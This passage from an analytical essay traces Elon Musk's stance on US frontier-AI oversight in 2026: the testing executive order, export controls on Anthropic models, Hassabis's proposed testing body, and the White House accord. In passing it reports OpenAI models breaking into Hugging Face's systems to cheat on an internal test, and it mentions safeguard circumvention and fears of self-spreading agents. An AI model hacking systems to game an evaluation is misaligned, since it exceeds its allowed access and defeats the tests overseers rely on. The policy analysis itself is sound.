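By February 2026 there was much less sign of concern for safety inside xAI. Mowshowitz reported that the few people who had worked on safety there had left. He quoted an article in The Verge in which two anonymous former employees described a company with almost no safety review. One called safety "a dead org". The other said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. The same person said engineers released changes immediately, and that for a long time no human reviewed them. The Verge also reported that an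 organization chart Musk had posted showed no safety team.

Musk replied on X that xAI had no safety team because "everyone's job is safety". He dismissed safety departments as powerless and said they existed to reassure outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX had no such departments and made the safest car and the safest rocket. Mowshowitz answered that both companies do employ safety teams, that Tesla's safety record was good but not the best, and that Musk had not addressed the claim about unreviewed changes. The former employees may have had grudges, but Musk defended xAI's lack of a safety department rather than disputing it.

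xAI also went to court against state AI laws. In the last days of 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On April 9, 2026, it sued to block a Colorado law under which developers of "high-risk" AI systems must take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment by automated systems. xAI argued that this violated the First Amendment and three other parts of the Constitution, according to PPC Land (2026). It said the law would force Grok to reflect the state's views on diversity instead of being objective.

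Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, less than a year after Trump had threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies. The department argued that the law both compels developers to discriminate by protected characteristics and lets them discriminate to promote diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

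Neither law was about catastrophic risk, so someone who wanted strict tests for dangerous models could consistently oppose both. But Insurance Journal's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over State’s New AI Law* (2026) reports that xAI's complaint about Colorado also objected to a "patchwork" of state rules that could hamper innovation and deter competition. That argument applies equally to a state law on frontier safety, including the one Musk had endorsed in 2024.

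## The testing order pulled and then signed, May and June 2026

In May 2026, sixteen months after revoking the Biden order, Trump prepared to sign an order on testing frontier models before release. He called off the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand, then signed almost the same text twelve days later. Several news organizations reported that Musk had helped talk him out of signing in May, but Musk denied it.

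### Why the administration wanted to test models

The main reason for the change was Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The company feared that hackers would use such a model to attack critical infrastructure, so it shared Mythos only with the government and a small group of American technology companies and financial institutions. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. The government therefore could not rely on one developer's caution.

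The White House had already begun to control access to Mythos case by case. It stopped Anthropic from sharing the model with more companies, according to press reports that Kahn cited, but scrutinized OpenAI's plans for GPT-5.5 less closely. An executive order would at least have given both companies the same procedure.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the administration's response to Mythos and wanted the order signed. The Washington Post, in a report reprinted as *Silicon override* (2026), named three officials who helped draft it: Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director; Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary; and Michael Kratsios, whose appointment as science adviser had worried some AI safety advocates. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, went further than the drafters by suggesting a licensing system like the one the Food and Drug Administration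 uses for medicines. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles rebuked him on social media, writing that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

The agencies also argued over who would run the tests. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job. The intelligence agencies had a reasonable case, because CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the most advanced knowledge of hacking.

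Anthropic and OpenAI both supported voluntary testing. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter asking for testing and approval of powerful models before release, which was much more than the order's drafters proposed. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, published a poll on May 22 in which 79 percent of Republican voters favored government safety testing before release. Musk would therefore have had allies for frontier oversight in the cabinet, in the industry and among Trump's most loyal voters, and conditions for pressing the case were much better than in January 2025.

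### The May draft

Politico published the unsigned draft on May 22 (Cai 2026, *Read Trump's unsigned AI executive order*), and Gizmodo also printed it in full in *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Most of it concerned the government's own defenses against hackers. Agencies would protect their networks, hire more security specialists, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools.

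Under the part on frontier models, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to set up a testing system. They would first develop classified tests of how well a model could carry out or assist cyberattacks. The NSA's director would then set the level at which a model became a "covered frontier model". A developer could ask whether a model qualified and, if it did, give the government access to it for up to 90 days. The developer and the government would also choose "trusted partners" who could use the model early to improve their security.

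The draft counted the 90 days back from the developer's planned release to other trusted partners, though news reports usually described the period as 90 days before public release. The partner release could come well before the public one, so a company that allowed the full 90 days might have kept ordinary customers waiting longer than three months.

The draft would not have required companies to take part. The drafters wrote that nothing in the section authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. They also limited the tests to cyber capabilities. Biden's order had listed biological weapons and evasion of human control among the dangers, but the draft included neither. The draft would have given the government some of the insight into frontier models that Musk had called for, though officials could have kept what they learned secret.

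The Treasury would also run a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. In Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, a technology industry source questioned the department's expertise, since CISA and NIST usually lead such work. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, thought Bessent's influence might explain the choice of the Treasury.

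Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors, considered the draft about as mild as a serious federal response could be, but took the objections to it seriously. Companies that took part would release their models later than those that did not. Developers had recently released six models in three months, so CAISI might not have been able to keep up. Officials who helped choose the trusted partners could favor some companies over others. The professors thought the security benefits outweighed these drawbacks.

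### Trump's change of mind on May 20 and 21

The White House shared a summary of the order with industry officials on Tuesday, May 19. Some companies wanted to cut the order's 90-day window to 14 days, according to three people quoted in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, a Politico report (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026). Officials also briefed David Sacks that week, who had stepped down as AI czar in late March but still advised Trump. He told them he could accept the order, though he wanted a shorter window.

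On Wednesday the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony the next afternoon. Officials were still arguing late that night about how burdensome the order would be. Sacks now warned that voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory.

Sacks called Trump on Thursday morning. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks did this without telling anyone, including his own staff, and "derailed it". Later that morning Trump told reporters in the Oval Office that he had postponed the signing. He said the United States was leading China in AI and he did not want to get in the way of that. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* quoted him as saying, "I really thought that could have been a blocker." The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives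 were already flying to Washington.

The Post reported Sacks's objections to the order and the drafters' replies. He said that companies would feel they needed government permission even under a voluntary system, and that reviews could delay minor updates. The drafters answered that 90 days was a maximum and that minor updates would not have to wait. Sacks also feared that a future president would abuse the system. Officials replied that the order would not bind a future president. That was true, but a later administration could still have found it easier to make an existing testing program compulsory than to build one.

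Four people told Politico that the White House postponed the ceremony partly because several chief executives, invited at short notice, could not come. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all planned to send someone more junior. Their absence could explain the postponement, but not Trump's complaints about the order itself.

### Reports of Musk's role and his denial

Three news organizations used unnamed sources to link Musk to the decision, but their accounts differ:

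- Semafor reported that Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to call off the order. Its sources said they succeeded by appealing to accelerationists, people who want AI developed fast with few legal limits, at the National Economic Council and in Vice President JD Vance's office.
- The Washington Post reported that technology leaders who spoke with Trump, including Musk and Zuckerberg, warned him that the testing system could hold back AI development. It cited three people familiar with the matter.
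- Axios reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But one of its sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". The same source called the order "just something doomers wanted", using a dismissive name for people who fear catastrophe from AI.

Musk replied on X, "This is false," and added, "I still don't know what was in that EO" (executive order). He said Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign". PYMNTS, a trade publication, quoted the post verbatim, and *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP report in Gulf News, carried nearly the same text. Meta likewise said Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only after the decision.

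Musk agreed that he and Trump had talked, but disputed the timing and any suggestion that he had caused the cancellation. One of the Post's sources supports him on timing, saying that Trump decided to postpone after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, then spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg on Thursday afternoon. Trump had already told reporters by then that he would not sign. Axios's timing conflicts with this account unless Musk and Trump spoke more than once.

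The same source added that after the afternoon calls, Trump told his staff that the order could not move forward. Musk might therefore have encouraged Trump to abandon the order even if he had no part in postponing it. But another federal official told the Post that the order was not dead, and Trump signed it less than two weeks later.

There is strong evidence that Sacks stopped the order, but only weak and contradictory evidence that Musk helped him. Politico's detailed account attributes the cancellation to Sacks and does not name Musk. The unnamed sources cannot be checked, and the three organizations may have spoken to some of the same people. White House officials embarrassed by the cancellation had a reason to blame outsiders, and Musk had a reason to deny lobbying against the kind of oversight he had once promised to seek. His claim not to know the order's contents is plausible, since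 xAI is not among the five companies that Frazier and Rozenshtein listed as invited.

Even so, Musk's denial is little comfort to the advocates who had placed their hopes in him. When the White House finally proposed a way for the government to examine frontier models, he said he did not know what the order contained. Nothing in his post suggested that he wanted Trump to change his mind and sign it.

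### The order of June 2

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the proposal, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models would keep getting more powerful. Officials worked on the proposal over the weekend and discussed it on Monday, June 1, at a White House meeting that Sacks joined by phone. Trump approved the order that night and signed it the next day. The article does not mention Musk.

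Sacks won some of what he wanted. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that he secured a shorter testing window and kept the system voluntary when others wanted it compulsory. A source also said that he and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause against licensing. But that clause was already in the May draft, word for word, so it was not a new concession.

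WIRED found few substantive changes in the final order apart from the cut from 90 days to 30. The published texts support that account more than CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, which described the order as significantly pared back. In the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA still sets the threshold and the Treasury still runs the clearinghouse.

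| | Biden order, October 2023 | Draft, May 2026 | Signed order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies do | Must report on training, security and test results | May give the government access to a model | May give the government access to a model |
| Length of access | None required | Up to 90 days before release to other trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
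| Models covered | Mainly those above a published computing threshold | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capabilities |
| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks |
| Government approval before release | Not required | Not required, and the text rules out using the section to create it | Not required, and the text rules out using the section to create it |

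An advantage of Trump's approach was that government testers can learn more from a model than from the company's report on it. But companies could refuse to take part, and the tests would cover only hacking.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". His criticism of the delay is fair, but the new order did not restore the old duties. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed the testing and the lack of compulsory licensing, but warned the administration not to use the order to punish companies for political reasons.

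Sacks called the 30-day limit "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying a release. He also said officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a large jump in cyber capabilities, such as Mythos. Trump's order does not include this restriction, so companies had to trust the NSA to set its classified threshold accordingly.

A person familiar with the matter told WIRED that, with the order signed, Bessent could explore talks with China about a similar framework, which had been on hold while the administration settled its own policy. Max Tegmark had wanted both countries to adopt safety standards. This was a small step in that direction, and it depended on Bessent, who had not been part of advocates' hopes in November 2024.

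### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department required a license for foreigners to use two commercial AI models. On Friday, June 12, it told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The company shut off both models for everyone that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Its less powerful models stayed available.

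Fable 5 was a version of Mythos for general use, with safeguards meant to block its most dangerous cyber abilities. According to Anthropic, officials acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. It believed the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, something GPT-5.5 could also do. The government did not publish its directive, so outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had described the evidence fairly.

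The Commerce Department could still restrict a model under export law without breaking the order, because Trump's disclaimer covered only the section on frontier testing and the order elsewhere preserved agencies' existing legal authority. For a company deciding whether to release a model, voluntary testing offered little security if the government could force the model offline anyway.

Some observers suspected the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether the June directive was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed the company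 for describing its own product as a weapon.

Ball also speculated that people worried about existential risk might welcome the directive because it could slow AI development. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it an arbitrary decision made without formal testing or an agreed threshold. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The Commerce Department had shown that it could take a frontier model off the market within hours, a power the Biden order never gave it. But this power would reduce the risk from AI only if officials used it on the right models, and there was no public evidence that they had a reliable way to choose them.

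Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, saying a license was "no longer required", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide. It could offer Mythos 5 to American organizations, but said in a statement summarized by MLex (2026) that it would coordinate with the government before giving more partners access.

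### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back an unreleased model. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described the request as the first of its kind. A source told Axios that the request came from the offices of Cairncross and Kratsios and was a response to the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. On June 24, Sam Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

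Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the government had to clear customers before they could use it. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". In OpenAI's own tests, the model did not reach the company's highest level of cyber risk. It found the beginnings of an attack on Firefox and Chrome but did not produce one that worked.

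This went further than the June order, which did not require the government to approve customers. The testing framework was not ready, since the agencies had until August 1 to design it. OpenAI's experience gave some support to Sacks's warning in May that a voluntary system could turn into compulsory approval. But it also fits Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning that without settled rules, officials would make improvised demands in private. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI accountability at the Wharton School, called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

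The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary in name only.

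## Musk's support for a slowdown and the fight over an industry regulator, July to December 2026

The controls that officials improvised for Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 made a permanent testing body more attractive, even to the companies it would oversee. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body, and Musk praised the idea within a week. In September, five days after Musk publicly agreed that AI companies should slow down, The Wall Street Journal reported that he had helped talk Trump out of creating the body.

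### Hassabis's plan for a testing body

Hassabis took as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggested a similar body, funded mostly by industry, to set standards for frontier models and test them. It would work in stages:

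1. The body would choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whatever country it came from.
2. Developers would voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceived people or tried to get around its safeguards.
3. Once the tests had proved reliable, they would become compulsory, and a model would have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States.
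4. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The voluntary stage closely resembled the order Trump had signed six weeks earlier, including the 30 days. The later stages went well beyond both that order and Biden's, neither of which required models to pass a test before release. Tests for deception would also have made loss of human control a concern of federal policy again. Because Hassabis defined frontier models by performance, his rules could cover a model that became dangerous without an enormous training run, which Biden's computing threshold might have missed.

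CAISI was short of money, and Hassabis wanted the new body to have substantial funding so that it could hire leading experts and pay for large-scale testing. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he described a board with mostly independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. AI companies would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them from the companies, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

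Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival companies and European officials. He told Axios that "the noises I've been hearing are very positive" and that he hoped the body would be running before the end of the year. He called the sudden freeze on Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call".

### Supporters, critics and Musk's alternative

Much of the industry welcomed the plan. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists as supporters Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, its AI chief Mustafa Suleyman, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the software company Box. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* (Peers) reports that the investors Ashton Kutcher and Chamath Palihapitiya also backed it. Even David Sacks, who had derailed the testing order in May, said the idea had merit and was better than having the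 government regulate frontier AI directly.

Musk also welcomed the plan, calling it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions" in a post on X quoted in Webull's *Elon Musk Just Agreed With Google*. The post was friendly but left him free to object to almost any detail. Fortune reported that in an interview recorded on July 20, he suggested a different arrangement, in which rival AI companies would review each other's frontier models before release and the government would act only as a last resort.

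Rivals would have the expertise and the incentive to find a model's faults, but they would also have an incentive to exaggerate them, since a delay for one company helps the others. In 2023 Musk had asked for an independent referee. Under peer review, his company would be one of the referees, and no independent party would be able to raise the alarm.

The day after the interview, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal test. Musk responded to a post about this and other recent advances with "We are in the Singularity", apparently meaning the point when AI improves too fast for people to predict or control.

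Some people who wanted more oversight thought Hassabis had asked for too little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about existential risk, said the plan lacked detail but was "definitely an improvement on the margin".

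Others doubted that a body could police the companies that paid for it. Kahn noted that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to mark high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it marked none, though a consulting firm counted at least 13 that deserved the label. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. An independent majority on the board would reduce this problem, but the body would still depend on the companies for its budget.

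### The White House version

The administration was already working on its own version. Kahn cited a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI standards body under the SEC and that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The SEC was a practical choice because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organization.

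Mark Zuckerberg raised concerns about the regulator in a call with Trump during the week of August 17. Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, credited Politico with uncovering the call. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026), citing a senior White House official, reported that Trump had made the call. Zuckerberg argued that the people appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach, but did not ask him to scrap the plan.

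In early September the White House was still weighing the body modeled on FINRA against a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. Constantin concluded that the argument was now about how much self-regulation to have, not whether to have any. That was true of the ratings scheme but less true of Hassabis's original plan, which would have ended in compulsory tests under federal supervision.

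Musk gave little public sign that he wanted a slowdown or an industry regulator. On September 1 he spoke by video link at a meeting of G20 governments on innovation, on a day of the program led by Michael Kratsios, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). He warned that too much regulation could stifle technological growth and predicted that AI might expand the world economy by 20 to 30 percent.

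### "Dario is right"

Eleven days later, Musk appeared to take the other side when he backed a call by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, Amodei argued that AI companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that an Anthropic employee had resigned that week, accusing the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives".

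Amodei wanted more time between major advances, rather than a halt, so that companies could evaluate each new model properly, according to *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026). He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors and progress becomes too fast for anyone to control. Citing the attack on Hugging Face, he warned that within six months AI agents might spread copies of themselves across the internet that nobody could remove. He argued that democracies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, because beyond that Chinese developers would pull ahead without taking the same care.

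Musk quoted the essay on X about an hour after it appeared and added, "Dario is right." Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that this shocked people who follow the industry, because Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. He had signed the pause letter in 2023, but by 2026 a slowdown would have applied to a business he had spent heavily to build.

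Altman posted his agreement at 12:30 p.m. that day, and Hassabis followed at 7 p.m. The four leaders made different promises.

- Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators with access to its internal work. He asked Washington to formalize the arrangement and to grant an antitrust waiver, so that competitors could coordinate on safety without breaking the laws against collusion.
- Altman said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". He had told Fortune the day before that the company would not sell shares to the public that year, because it had too much safety work to do.
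- Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work.
- Musk made no commitment for his company.

Musk's three words leave it unclear whether he agreed with Amodei's remedy, since he could have accepted only the account of the danger. SpaceXAI, as xAI was now called, already had an agreement to let CAISI evaluate its models before release. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) had reported the agreement in May. But Anthropic and OpenAI had similar agreements and were now offering more. The difference matters because OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and an evaluator who sees a model only shortly before its release cannot catch that kind of accident in time.

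Still, this was the most useful thing Musk had said for AI safety advocates since Trump took office. He owned a leading AI company and had access to the president, and he had publicly accepted that the industry was moving too fast.

### Trump's response

Trump rejected the idea the next day, Sunday, September 13, when reporters asked him about it at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject and said they were warning of things that would not happen.

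Trump already knew, without hearing it from Musk, that some people in the industry were afraid. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development. Three days before the golf tournament, Trump had dismissed fears of human extinction outright. In 2024 Max Tegmark had hoped that political leaders would change course once they learned of the danger. By now Trump had heard the warning from the leaders of several AI companies and did not believe it.

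Sacks replied that Saturday night by challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to bend rules to their advantage. His argument has some merit, because Amodei and Altman could have slowed their own training that week. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers and influence to one that does not. That is why Amodei had asked for a waiver and Hassabis wanted a body that could coordinate a slowdown among all the companies.

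### The reported lobbying against the regulator

On September 17 The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded Trump, in separate appeals, not to create the regulator. *젠슨황·저커버그·머스크, 트럼프 설득해 AI규제기구 무산* (권, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, attributed the account to several unnamed sources. They said the men had argued that the body would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with the strongest models.

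According to *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜* (정, 2026), a summary for the Korean news site iNews24, the executives also objected to how the body would be set up and run, and leaned toward keeping the existing system of regulation. Wiles and Bessent had been arguing for stronger oversight, while Sacks was telling Trump to keep regulation to a minimum.

The published summaries conflict on when Musk contacted Trump. According to 정, each man met Trump in "recent weeks". Duprey (2026), in *Gang of 3*, an article on an investment site, described separate calls "last week", which would mean roughly September 7 to 13. 정's version fits better with Zuckerberg's call, which took place in August. If it is right, Musk probably spoke to Trump before posting "Dario is right" on September 12, because only the last few days of those "recent weeks" came after the post. But none of the summaries gives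 a date for Musk, and even Duprey's version would allow a conversation before or after the post.

The order affects how badly the report reflects on him. If he lobbied first, he might have changed his mind after reading Amodei's essay, or after another summer of escaped AI agents. If he lobbied afterward, he publicly endorsed a slowdown and then privately opposed a body that could have organized one. There is no sign that he went back to Trump to argue for the regulator after September 12.

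Musk wrote on X that the similar story about the May testing order was false, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He is not known to have denied the September story, but this is only weak evidence that it was accurate, since he may have ignored it or answered in a post that attracted no coverage. Both stories rested on unnamed sources and linked Musk with Zuckerberg, and in both cases Trump had other reasons to say no. He was already hostile to new rules and worried about China, and he was hearing from Sacks. It is therefore more likely that Musk lobbied against the regulator than that his lobbying decided the matter.

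### Could he back a slowdown and oppose this regulator?

Wanting AI companies to slow down does not strictly contradict opposing a particular regulator. The objection attributed to Musk was also reasonable. Under Hassabis's plan, leading developers would pay for the body and help write its first tests, so they could shape the rules for the companies behind them. FINRA's critics had described much the same problem among stockbrokers. Amodei had also wanted a different kind of agency, and nobody took that as proof that he opposed oversight.

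But Amodei wanted a stronger agency in its place. According to summaries of the Journal's report, Musk and the others preferred the existing system, which was mainly voluntary tests and whatever officials could improvise with export controls. That system had no way to pace frontier development. Hassabis's plan included a coordinated slowdown, so blocking the body without proposing a replacement also blocked the most developed mechanism for doing what Amodei asked.

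The fear of entrenchment also applied less to Musk than to a small startup. Hassabis would have exempted developers with models below the frontier. SpaceXAI's best models would very probably have counted as frontier models, so the company would have had a say in the tests along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If Musk thought those three would still dominate, he could have asked Trump for a bigger independent majority or for funding from the SEC. He may have done so, but the accounts mention complaints about how the body would be set up and no counterproposal.

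His July idea of peer review offers the best way to reconcile the post with the lobbying. He may have believed that developers should slow down and check each other's work, with the government stepping in only if that failed. That would be a retreat from the referee he had asked for in 2023 and the regulatory body he told Tucker Carlson in 2024 he would push for. If he did believe this, he no longer wanted the independent oversight that advocates had counted on him to bring to Trump, except as a last resort.

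### The White House lunch and accord

Less than two weeks after the Journal's story, Trump gave the industry something close to that arrangement. On September 29 he invited technology leaders to lunch at the White House. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) describes a seating chart Trump posted, which placed Musk on his left and Huang on his right. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Nadella, Google's Sundar Pichai and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also attended, as did Bessent, Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson.

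Trump told reporters afterward that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". He said the country already had regulation through the Justice Department and the FBI. Earlier that day he had promised never to stifle the technology's growth.

Musk, Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Pichai and Zuckerberg signed a short agreement with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of checks that the accord asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

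1. controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) during training and use, including dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work and that someone fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them.

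Companies should also ensure that their models do not break into other systems, a response to the incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. The signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that he also compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks treated it as closer to complete, writing on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

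Musk seems to have done no more than sign the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to Meta chief Mark Zuckerberg, who began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, according to an unnamed source. Zuckerberg had therefore reportedly helped to stop a regulator and then supplied the voluntary pledge that Trump adopted instead.

Still, Musk promised more by signing than he had in his post about Amodei. In February he had defended xAI's lack of a safety team by saying safety was everyone's job. The document he had now signed called for a team to check a company's controls, an outside auditor to check them again and a board committee to supervise both. Keeping this promise would change his company a great deal. But the auditors would report to the company's own board, so the public would have little way of knowing whether he had kept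 it.

Four proposals in less than three months would have put different people in charge of checking frontier models:

| Proposal | Who would do the checking | Legal force | Musk's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body, July | Experts at an industry-funded body under federal supervision | Voluntary, then compulsory | Praised it in July, then reportedly lobbied against it |
| Peer review, July | Rival AI companies | Government as a last resort | Suggested it himself |
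| Amodei's call for pacing, September | Outside evaluators inside each company | Company promises, which he wanted government to formalize | Said "Dario is right" but made no commitment |
| White House accord, September | Company staff, an outside auditor and board members | None | Signed it |

### Musk's public position from October to December

Musk stayed close to Trump after the lunch. Trump had made "super intelligence" the official federal term on the day of the accord, and on October 4 Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI to match. According to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026), this would be the unit's third name in a year, and Musk had set no date for the change.

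Bills in Congress gave Musk another chance to support binding rules. Berkowitz reported in September that members were begging Johnson to keep the House in session to do something about AI, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. By early December, several less drastic bills on frontier AI were under discussion. Musk is not known to have spoken for or against any of them, though he may have mentioned one in passing on X.

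Musk came closest to a position on federal legislation that fall in the accord, where he and the other signers accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations.

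## Explanations for Musk's conduct and the limits of relying on an insider

Musk posted "Dario is right" and signed the White House accord, but he does not seem to have campaigned for any binding rule on frontier models between November 2024 and December 2026. He may have been busy with other things, or had less influence than advocates thought. He may have been protecting xAI, or believed the world would be safer if his own lab won. Or he may have distrusted the people who would regulate. He could have had several of these reasons at once, but each implies somewhat different behavior.

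### Other priorities

In January 2025 Transformer gave distraction as the most likely explanation for Musk's conduct, citing his focus on government efficiency and on "picking fights with foreign leaders". If he only lacked time, he would probably have ignored all AI policy while he ran DOGE and returned to it after he left.

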